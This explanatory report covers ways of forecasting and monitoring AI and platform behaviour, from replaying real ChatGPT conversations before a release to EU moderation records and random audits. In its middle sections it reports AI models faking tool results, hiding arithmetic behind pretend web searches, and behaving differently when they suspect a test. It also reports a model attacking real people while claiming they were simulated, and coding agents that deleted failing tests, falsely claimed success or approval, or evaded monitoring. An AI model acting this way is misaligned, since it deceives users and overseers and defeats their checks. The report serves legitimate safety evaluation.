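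Neither method shows what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed at once. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that participants in feed experiments still see posts shaped by people who use the ordinary algorithm. If X showed fewer angry political posts to a few thousand participants, the people who write them would barely notice, but if it did so for everyone, they would lose much of their audience and might calm down, leave or express their anger in new ways. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them, but their experiment couldn't test this.

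Results from one platform or year may also not apply to another. In Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, the researchers Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that what was true of Twitter four years ago may not be relevant to X. Some findings do last. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) recounts an experiment by Twitter's own team and academics on about two million users, in which the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources. Gauthier and colleagues, who measured political content differently and after Elon Musk had bought the company, also found that the algorithm favoured conservative posts.

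## Replaying real ChatGPT conversations before a release

The Facebook and X experiments measured feeds that people were already using. A company that stores its users' conversations can test a new model before release by giving it the messages that people sent to the old one. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT and calls it deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) compared forecasts made this way with what the models did in real use.

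### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers draw random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message, which gives them a "prefix", and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close to ChatGPT's as the researchers can manage.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
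4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the instructions for a grading model, and count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, they grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for a lasagne recipe and then wrote, "How many calories is that?" The prefix ends with that question, and the test doesn't use GPT-5.2's answer to it or any later turns. GPT-5.4 answers the question instead, and the grader checks, among other things, whether GPT-5.4 presented a number as fact when its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

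Williams and colleagues write r(X→Y) for the rate of a behaviour when model X answers prefixes from conversations with model Y, and r(X) for the rate when X is in real use. The first is a good forecast of the second if the two are close. If GPT-5.4 invented a tool's results in 400 of 200,000 replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2 conversations, r(GPT-5.4→GPT-5.2) would be 0.2%, or 200 per 100,000.

Using real conversation prefixes avoids most of the doubts about the realism of simulated posts and gives the model everything the user said earlier. But the replay covers only one reply. A user who gets a more flattering answer from the new model may then ask something they would never have asked the old one, and the logs don't contain that question. In preliminary tests, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

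### What the researchers counted

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not apply to uses such as a lawyer uploading a contract.

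The GPT-5.4 analysis covered 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, harassment and help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly kinds of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or to be working in the background. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final reply in each conversation, both in the replay and in real use.

Using one grader for both sets makes the comparison fair, but the forecast then predicts the grader's labels. If the grader mistook friendly uses of a reclaimed slur for hate equally often in both sets, the forecast could match the observed rate perfectly even though both rates were wrong. An accurate forecast is therefore not evidence of construct validity, which needs a separate check against people's judgements.

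OpenAI was also auditing its own product, so the audit was not independent. But the researchers preregistered the GPT-5.4 study by filing their forecasts and scoring rules with an outside registry before they looked at the results. Readers can therefore see which predictions failed.

### When disallowed content changed a lot

OpenAI already had another way to predict misbehaviour, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, called Challenging Prompts. It reports new models' results on these prompts in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with each model. Williams and colleagues compared how well the two methods predicted whether each kind of disallowed content would become more or less common.

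Across three releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the rate of a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

Results on selected prompts can mislead, as they did for violent wrongdoing. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 4.1% of the difficult prompts in this category, up from 1.8% for GPT-5. In real use, the rate of unsafe replies fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. A model can get worse on the kinds of requests that earlier models handled badly and still improve on the far more varied requests that people normally make.

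The gap between 12 and 7 somewhat exaggerates the replay's advantage, though. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer. The prompts therefore predicted no direction of change, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. Without extremism, the replay got 9 of 10 cases right and the Challenging Prompts got 7. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the replay got 20 right and the Challenging Prompts got 16.

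The restriction to large changes also depends on hindsight. It makes sense to care more about a doubling of hateful replies than a 5% rise, but before a release nobody knows which categories will change by a factor of 1.5. A company with 27 forecasts therefore could not tell which ones belonged to the group with the better record.

### Against a forecast of no change

The researchers preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4. They expected the replay to predict rates better than a forecast that repeated GPT-5.2's rates (H1) and better than estimates based on the Challenging Prompts (H2). They also expected that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in about 0.003% or more of real replies (H3).

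To score the forecasts for H1 and H2, they used a standard measure of how improbable a forecast made the actual outcome. If *p* is the forecast rate and *r* the observed rate, the score for a category is:

loss = −[ *r* × ln(*p*) + (1 − *r*) × ln(1 − *p*) ]

A lower loss is better, and the loss is lowest when *p* equals *r*. The researchers averaged it over all the categories. They produced three sets of results because they improved the replay after GPT-5.4's release and later found mistakes in their figures. In the table, the *p*-value is the probability of an average advantage at least this large if neither forecast were really better.

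| Version of the forecasts | Categories where replay beat "no change" | *p*-value | Categories where replay beat Challenging Prompts | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before the release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, improved replay, outcomes still unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, with mistakes corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

H1 failed in every version. The final result for H2 is just below the usual 0.05 threshold, but the researchers don't treat it as confirmation because they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes. Correcting both mistakes made the replay's results look worse. Only the forecasts in the first row were made strictly before the release, and they did not significantly beat either alternative.

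The individual forecasts were very uneven. These are some of the final figures, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
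| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase that a forecast of no change would have missed. In the average, large errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking cancelled out this success. The score also gives common behaviours more weight than rare ones, so the replay's better forecast of hate had little effect on it.

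Judged by the ratio between the forecast and the actual rate, the replay was closer than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by more than a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed by less. Relying on the old rates unless the replay shows a large shift would not always work, because the replay can predict a large shift in the wrong direction. For calculator hacking, it predicted a fall from 11.0 to 1.7, but the rate tripled.

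Summary figures can hide this problem. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies would be about 15 or 7. For GPT-5.4, however, repeating GPT-5.2's rates would also have given a median error of about 1.5. The strong correlation between forecast and actual rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale) can hide the problem too, because some behaviours are always much more common than others, so even a forecast of no change would correlate well.

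### Calculator hacking and the two sources of error

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The researchers later found the behaviour by running their automated audit on a replay for that model, so OpenAI could have caught it this way before the release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

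The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new, which agrees with H3 but gave no second chance to test discovery. The 0.003% threshold comes from the sample of 700,000 conversations, in which a behaviour that common would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers assumed that their audit finds any new behaviour that occurs at least ten times, so a subtle deception that the audit cannot recognise could be more common than 0.003%.

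The forecast of 1.7 for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. To find out why, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, after its release. This lets them split the error in two:

r(5.4→5.2) ÷ r(5.4) = [ r(5.4→5.2) ÷ r(5.4→5.4) ] × [ r(5.4→5.4) ÷ r(5.4) ]

The first bracket measures the effect of a changing conversation mix, because the model and the replay environment are the same and only the source of the conversations differs. The second measures how faithfully the replay reproduces ChatGPT, because the conversations come from the same source but one rate is from the replay and the other from real use.

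With a perfect replay environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The conversation mix can therefore explain a factor of at most 2.5 out of the 21, which leaves a factor of at least 8 for the environment. The researchers suspect the main cause was the replay software, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT and which they have since changed. Tools are a harder problem because a web search repeated months later returns different pages.

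The two errors can also cancel out. If the replay halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will look accurate, but it may fail at the next release when only one error remains. A company can check the environment before a release by replaying the current model's conversations with the current model, since r(5.2→5.2) should match r(5.2).

Errors from the conversation mix are harder to prevent. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT's hidden instructions may explain part of that. Using only the most recent conversations would probably help, but old conversations can't show what people will ask a new model that can do things its predecessor couldn't.

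### Whether a model can tell it is being tested

Replaying real conversations should also reduce evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it will look safer than it is. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2 throughout. They had a separate copy of the model classify whole conversations as real use or a test. They had a monitor look for explicit statements in the model's reasoning that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model pursues the goals it is supposed to. They had another monitor look for any reasoning about how the model was being overseen or graded, which they call metagaming.

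| Material | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Conventional tests | 98.9–100% | 0–26.8% | 0.84–76.0% |

By all three measures, replayed conversations were much closer to real ones than conventional tests were. The few real conversations that the classifier labelled as tests mostly came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

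The conventional tests were easy to spot, partly because they included competition mathematics and coding benchmarks. The classifier's reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The comparison left out the Challenging Prompts, which also come from real conversations and may look just as natural as a replay. It therefore shows that real prompts have an advantage over artificial ones, but not whether random prompts are better than difficult ones.

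In this experiment, GPT-5.2 also continued its own conversations, whereas in a forecast the new model continues conversations containing its predecessor's replies. A new model that detected the difference in style might become suspicious, and this experiment could not test for that.

### Why recognising a test may not change behaviour

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before their release. In December 2026 it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the most capable models, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster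 than expected.

The 96% does not reveal how far the test results are wrong. Suppose that two models each suspect a test in 96% of test cases and never in real use. The first takes a harmful action 10% of the time whatever it suspects. The second does so 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time otherwise. The test will show these rates:

first model: 0.96 × 10% + 0.04 × 10% = 10%

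second model: 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.36%

In real use, both models take the harmful action 10% of the time. The auditor estimates this rate correctly for the first model but underestimates it by a factor of about seven for the second, even though both models recognise tests equally often. To tell them apart, the auditor has to measure how a model's behaviour changes with its suspicion of being tested, for example by giving it the same task with and without signs of a test.

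In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) similarly separates awareness of a test from a change in behaviour, and complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 barely estimates the change. Anthropic did examine the model's internal activity during its own behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a judging model found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. That is more informative than the rate at which the model recognises tests, but as cheema points out, it doesn't show whether the choices became safer or more harmful, or by how much.

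Williams and colleagues' monitors likewise judged that metagaming often influenced decisions in alignment tests, but they relied on the model's reasoning and actions and did not compare its behaviour with and without the suspicion. Written reasoning can also omit the suspicion. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, an earlier model, was "not always verbalized".

Suspicion doesn't always make a model behave better, either. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the task by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly,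 that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real.

Models rarely suspect that replayed conversations are tests, which removes one reason to distrust forecasts based on them. The forecasts can still be wrong, as the one for calculator hacking was.

### Coding agents and simulated tools

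A chatbot may need no tools to reply, or only a web search, but a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, edit them and contact other services. Many of those files and services have changed by the time of a replay. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would also be dangerous, because it could do the damage that the researchers want to forecast.

Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult four sources:

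- the original record, including any errors the tools had returned
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

If the new agent opened the same file as the old one, the simulator could return the same contents. If the agent issued a command that nobody had run before, the simulator could run it in the copy.

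To check realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4-based judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulation 11.6% of the time without the extra sources and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had refined the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a different or stronger judge might still find signs of simulation that this one missed.

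The rates of misbehaviour are better evidence. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use. The replay also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. But the sample included only tasks for which the researchers had the complete code, and work that depends heavily on outside systems may be harder to simulate.

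OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, includes both a deployment simulation of internal Codex use and an evaluation with Challenging Prompts.

### WildChat for outside auditors

Auditors outside OpenAI can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use public ones, such as WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. (The collection shares its name with one of the models that Chance and Chang tested.) Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their anonymised chats.

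Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On average, the resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but would be a weak basis for choosing between them.

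*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. An auditor could therefore distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100, but could not reliably distinguish 10 in 100,000 from 50 in 100,000. The replay also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though the conversations took place years before the behaviour appeared.

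WildChat is much less useful for tasks with tools. In the six categories most closely connected to tools, including calculator hacking and false claims about finished work, Sheahan and Carroll report raw errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories. A few extreme errors probably account for much of that figure, because the average error across all the misalignment categories, including these six, was only a factor of 3.6. The weakness is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the conversations they sampled had no more than two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting. All the real rates came from ChatGPT, so the errors for a coding agent such as Codex could be even larger.

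Outside auditors also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to determine whether the model was less confident than its answer suggested.

The published accuracy may also be too optimistic for outsiders. Sheahan and Carroll ran the WildChat conversations through the same safety systems that OpenAI's models have in real use. An outside auditor would normally use the API, and Wang and colleagues found that the API and the chat window can give different results. The auditor also can't check a forecast after the release unless the company publishes the real rates.

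Auditors can use public conversations to compare models from different companies, which don't share private logs with each other. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to check the responses for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with synthetic conversations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. The researchers don't know why. WildChat may reveal something about the serious risks Petri targets, such as deception and resistance to oversight, or Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up. The researchers also worried that GPT-5.4 might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge instead gave almost the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias.

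### How rare a harm a replay can catch

A replay can reveal a behaviour only if it occurs in the sample. If a behaviour has rate *p* and the replay contains *n* independent replies, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a rate of 0.003%, *p* is 0.00003. In 100,000 replies, the chance of never seeing the behaviour is 0.99997 to the power of 100,000, or about 5%, which leaves a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A sample of that size contains three occurrences on average. As a rule of thumb, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour needs a sample large enough to contain three cases on average.

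| True rate | Chance of seeing it in 100,000 replies | Chance in 1 million replies | Replies needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100,000 (0.003%) | 95% | Almost 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 39% | 99% | 600,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 10% | 30 million |

OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, but such behaviours can still matter. If a model gives a billion replies, a failure that occurs once in 10 million replies will happen about 100 times. That may be tolerable if the failure is a rude remark, but not if it is working instructions to make a weapon.

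Seeing a behaviour once is also not enough to estimate its rate. One case in 100,000 replies is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000. If the grader misses half of the cases, the chance of catching a behaviour with a rate of 0.003% falls from 95% to 78%. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, the auditor will find about ten false alarms for every three real cases, and someone will have to read every flagged reply.

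Oversampling risky conversations reduces the number of replies needed to find a rare failure. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations is about explosives, and a model gives dangerous help in 1 in 1,000 of those and in no others. The overall rate is 1 in 10 million, so a random replay would need about 30 million replies for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. A replay of only conversations about explosives would need about 3,000. The auditor could then reweight the result to match real frequencies, as de la Cuesta and colleagues do with experiments. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling of this kind as a future improvement.

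The shortcut works only if the auditor knows where to look and the logs contain enough such conversations. In this example, finding 3,000 would take a pool of about 30 million. The shortcut doesn't help with failures that depend on something absent from the old conversations, such as a new tool that lets the model send money. For those failures, developers need targeted tests in which experts write the dangerous requests or build the situation from scratch. These tests can show that a model is capable of a harmful act, but not how often it will happen. Monitoring after the release may catch some of the failures that the tests miss.

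## Moderation records and random checks as field monitoring

After a system is released, an auditor can look at what it did instead of forecasting what it will do. The company running the system can read its own logs, but outsiders usually see only what the company chooses to publish. The European Union has partly changed this for online platforms by requiring them to publish a record of each decision to restrict a user's content. The EU's database has collected billions of these records, but they leave out most of what an auditor would need to judge whether a decision was right.

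### What the European database contains

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, a platform that removes or restricts a post must give the user a statement of reasons. It must also send the statement, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. In early September 2026, the Commission counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 active platforms in the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Of these decisions, 43% were fully automated.

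Many of the decisions have nothing to do with speech. *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a website that summarises the data by month, reports that a few marketplaces dominate the totals and that Google Shopping delists hundreds of millions of products a month. The 43% figure is therefore a poor guide to how social media platforms treat posts.

The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out what each statement must contain.

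| What an auditor might want to know | In the database? |
|---|---|
| What the platform did, such as removing a post or suspending an account | Yes |
| Whether it relied on the law or on its own rules | Yes, with an explanation |
| Whether it acted on a report or on its own initiative | Yes |
| Whether software found the content or made the decision | Yes |
| When the user posted the content and when the restriction began | Yes |
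| The language of the post | Optional |
| Whether the issue was hate speech | Optional; the required category is the broader "illegal or harmful speech" |
| The post, its thread and its author's profile | No |
| The result of an appeal | No |
| Posts that the platform left alone | No |

A statement might show that software removed a Spanish text post as harmful speech on the day it appeared. The statement could look the same whether the user was greeting a friend as "my cholo" or threatening a neighbour.

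The records are also hard to track over long periods. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the daily files stay available for 540 days and then go into an archive. Under that policy, an auditor in early December 2026 could no longer download files from before mid-June 2025, although a dashboard keeps summary statistics for five years.

### What researchers found in the records

*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), by Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, examined all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. Facebook, Instagram and X described extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports, but their statements in the database did not show it.

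The Commission later introduced standard templates for the platforms' reports and adjusted the database to match. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked whether this had helped by comparing 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 with the same eight platforms' reports for that period. The table shows how many times some of the platforms acted on their own initiative to enforce their own rules, in millions. The two columns should match.

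| Platform | Database | Platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 | 171.8 |
| TikTok | 169.2 | 258.7 |
| Snapchat | 0.7 | 19.8 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 | 30.0 |
| X | None | 20.9 |

An auditor relying on the database would conclude that X never enforces its own rules unprompted. X submitted only about 220,000 statements in those six months, nearly all of them about synthetic media. It marked almost every decision as involving no automation, yet also recorded acting on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues consider this combination implausible. X's own report was among the best of the eight, so they suspect that separate teams prepare the report and the database submissions.

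The law requires platforms to submit statements "without undue delay", but the median delay was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X. TikTok submitted no statements on 36 days. A researcher watching the database during an election could mistake such a gap for a pause in moderation.

Platforms must also state in these reports how accurate their automated moderation is. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for users' content, with a precision of 86% and a recall of 0.15%. If all three figures describe the same content, about 1.1% of it broke the rules, and software that flagged nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate. The recall figure may be a mistake or rest on an unusual definition, but outsiders can't check it because neither the database nor the report includes the content.

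### Yearly audits and requests for data

The DSA provides two further ways to examine the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether the platform meets its duties under the Act, such as explaining removals, handling complaints, and assessing and reducing the risks its service creates. They also check whether it keeps any commitments it has made under codes of conduct, including the one on illegal hate speech.

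The platform has to give its auditors access to relevant data and premises, which most academic auditors never get. But the auditors mainly assess whether the platform complies with the law, and they give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. They could correctly report that a platform has a working complaints process without estimating how many harmless posts it removes. The platform may also delete confidential information from the version of the audit report it publishes.

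Article 40 lets researchers themselves request data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and like counts. Since 29 October 2025, when detailed rules took effect, they can also apply for internal data through a national regulator. To qualify, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as effects on fundamental rights, or a platform's measures against those risks. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

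An auditor studying reclaimed slurs could use this route to request a random sample of removed posts containing a particular word, along with their threads. The auditor could then run an experiment like Davidson's on posts that a platform actually removed. But getting the data may be slow. Trujillo and colleagues cite 2024 research that found substantial barriers to access, and a 2026 paper on the continuing standoff between researchers and platforms.

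### What monitoring adds to experiments

Good field data show the whole system's decisions on real inputs at their real frequencies, so the results don't need reweighting. They can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, such as the incomplete screen behind the removal of the Argentine poem.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of the sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent, asked to update a set of tests, deleted a test it had failed to convert and then said it had converted them all. Others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, which someone designing a conventional test might never have thought to check.

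These rates come from sessions in a public dataset and in the traffic of Transluce, where Zhang works. Programmers who share their sessions may give agents different tasks from those who don't, so the rates may not hold for programmers in general.

### What monitoring cannot see

A record of a decision does not show what would have happened if the decision had been different. If a platform removes an insult within seconds, nobody learns whether the person insulted would have taken it as a joke. Employers who check a hiring model against employees' later performance have the same difficulty, because they never see how the rejected applicants would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A platform could learn more by leaving a small random share of borderline posts online and watching what follows, but this would be hard to justify for threats or private sexual images.

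Changes in the records can also have several causes. Suppose a platform's removals for hate speech double in a month. Users may have posted more hate, the platform may have tightened its rules, or new software may be making more mistakes. According to Trujillo and colleagues, Pinterest submitted about 0.5 statements per monthly user in its early data. In the second half of 2025, it submitted about 2. Part of the increase may be because the later figure covers a longer period, but the records don't show how much of the rest came from more violations, stricter enforcement or different reporting.

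The definitions in the database also change. On 1 July 2025, the Commission renamed the label "Hate speech" to "Illegal incitement to violence and hatred based on protected characteristics (hate speech)". A platform that used the label less often afterwards may simply have stopped applying it to hateful but legal posts.

Like checking OpenAI's forecasts after a release, most monitoring depends on the company's cooperation. Users' complaints are a partial exception, since people can make them public.

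### From appeals to an error rate

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts. Users appeal 100 of the removals, and the platform reverses 50. Even if every appeal decision is right, the error rate for all 1,000 removals could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, because the appeals don't show how many of the other 900 were wrong.

| Removals | Number | Wrong removals |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 50 | 50 |
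| Appealed and upheld | 50 | 0 |
| Never appealed | 900 | 0 to 900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 to 950 |

The error rate therefore lies between 5% and 95%. A critic could accurately say that half of all appeals succeed, and the platform that it reversed only 5% of its removals, but neither figure estimates the error rate, because users decide which removals to appeal. Some people with a good case don't know they can appeal, and others give up because earlier appeals failed.

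A random review solves most of this problem. The auditor draws 200 of the 1,000 removals at random, whether or not anyone appealed, and has people check them. If they find 30 errors, the estimated error rate is 30 ÷ 200 = 15%, and the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) = 0.049, or about 5 percentage points

The platform probably made between 100 and 200 mistakes, with 150 as the best estimate. Appeals corrected 50 of them, so about 100 of the 900 users who never appealed had a post wrongly removed. An auditor could not have learned this from appeals alone, even with many years of data.

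Repeating the review also lets the auditor track errors when appeals become easier. Suppose the platform adds a prominent appeal button, and the next 1,000 removals bring 300 appeals and 90 reversals. If a new random review again finds an error rate of about 15%, moderation has probably changed little even though reversals have almost doubled, and more of the people whose posts were wrongly removed are getting them back.

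The accuracy of the estimate depends on the reviewers, who need the same context as any moderator. If they recognise only two-thirds of the wrong removals and find 30, the sample contains 45, and the true rate is 22.5%. Mixing in posts that the platform left online also helps, because reviewers then don't know which decision they are checking.

Random samples are less useful for small groups. If 40 of the 1,000 removed posts contain a reclaimed slur, a sample of 200 will include about eight of them, too few for a reliable estimate. Reviewing all 40 would take only about 32 more checks and would show whether people who write such posts have far more posts removed by mistake than other users do.

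### Violations left online

A review of removals cannot measure the violations a platform missed, so auditors also need a random sample of the posts left online. Suppose the 1,000 removals came from a million posts, leaving 999,000 online. The auditor draws 10,000 of those at random, and reviewers find that 20 (0.2%) break the rules. The estimate is then about 2,000 violations still online, with a 95% range of roughly 1,200 to 3,100.

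The auditor can now estimate recall. About 850 of the 1,000 removals were correct, so the platform caught 850 of roughly 2,850 violations:

recall = 850 ÷ (850 + 2,000) = 30%

Uncertainty about the missed violations alone puts recall anywhere from about 22% to 41%. A platform could publish the 15% error rate as evidence of careful moderation while leaving most violations online. It could also raise recall by removing every doubtful post, but that would increase the error rate. An auditor needs both samples to distinguish better moderation from a change in strictness.

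The second sample has to be much larger because violations are rare among the posts left online. Auditors can save work by checking more of the posts that the software nearly removed and then reweighting the results, but they must also check some posts that the software rated harmless. Otherwise they will never find the coded insults and disguised spellings that it misses.

### Why the same test record can hide opposite outcomes

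A single random review describes a system only at the time of the review. Two papers from October 2026 explain why monitoring has to continue even if the system passed every test before its release. The first, *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026), considers an AI agent that proposes a new rule about who may access what. The rule handles every stored request correctly, and in one possible future it stays safe. In another possible future, different people start using a sensitive route, and the rule harms a small group of them.

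The argument assumes that both futures produce exactly the same evidence before release, and that the right decision is to deploy the rule in one and hold it back in the other. An auditor who has only that evidence must then behave the same way in both cases. Let *p* be the probability that the auditor deploys the rule, *q* the probability of holding it back, and *r* the probability of declining to decide. These add up to 1, so:

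*p* + *q* = 1 − *r*

The auditor mistakenly decides to deploy with probability *p* in the harmful future and mistakenly holds back with probability *q* in the safe one. Since *p* + *q* = 1 − *r*, at least one of these probabilities is (1 − *r*) ÷ 2 or more. An auditor who declines to decide 20% of the time (*r* = 0.2) will therefore be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two futures, however well they analyse the same evidence.

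Behera and Payal use a standard statistical argument to explain why an auditor can't know from a clean test record that no harmful future is consistent with it. They built 272 matched pairs of simulated futures, involving access rules, schedules and shared servers, and confirmed that nine decision rules made identical choices within each pair. The simulations can't show how often real systems face such a pair. A good test can still catch a fault that does appear in the test record.

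Fresh observations after the decision can separate the two futures. Behera and Payal's monitor records whether each outcome was harmful and estimates a harm rate for every group. It approves the update only if even the highest plausible rate for each group is within a set limit, and holds it back if the lowest plausible rate for any group is above the limit. Otherwise, it returns "cannot determine". With *G* groups, *n* outcomes for a group and an overall error allowance of *α*, the margin around that group's observed rate is:

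margin = √[ ln(2*G* × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ *α*) ÷ (2*n*) ]

The extra *n*(*n* + 1) makes the margin wider than usual, which lets the auditor check the results after every observation without raising the risk of a false alarm above *α*. Suppose the limit is 15%, *α* is 5%, and there are two groups, one of which makes up 2% of users and has a harm rate of 25%. After 20,000 observations, about 400 concern that group, and the margin is 14 percentage points. The plausible range is then 11% to 39%, which includes the limit, so the result is inconclusive. With 10,000 outcomes for the group, the margin would be about 3.4 points, and the harm rate would be clearly above the limit.

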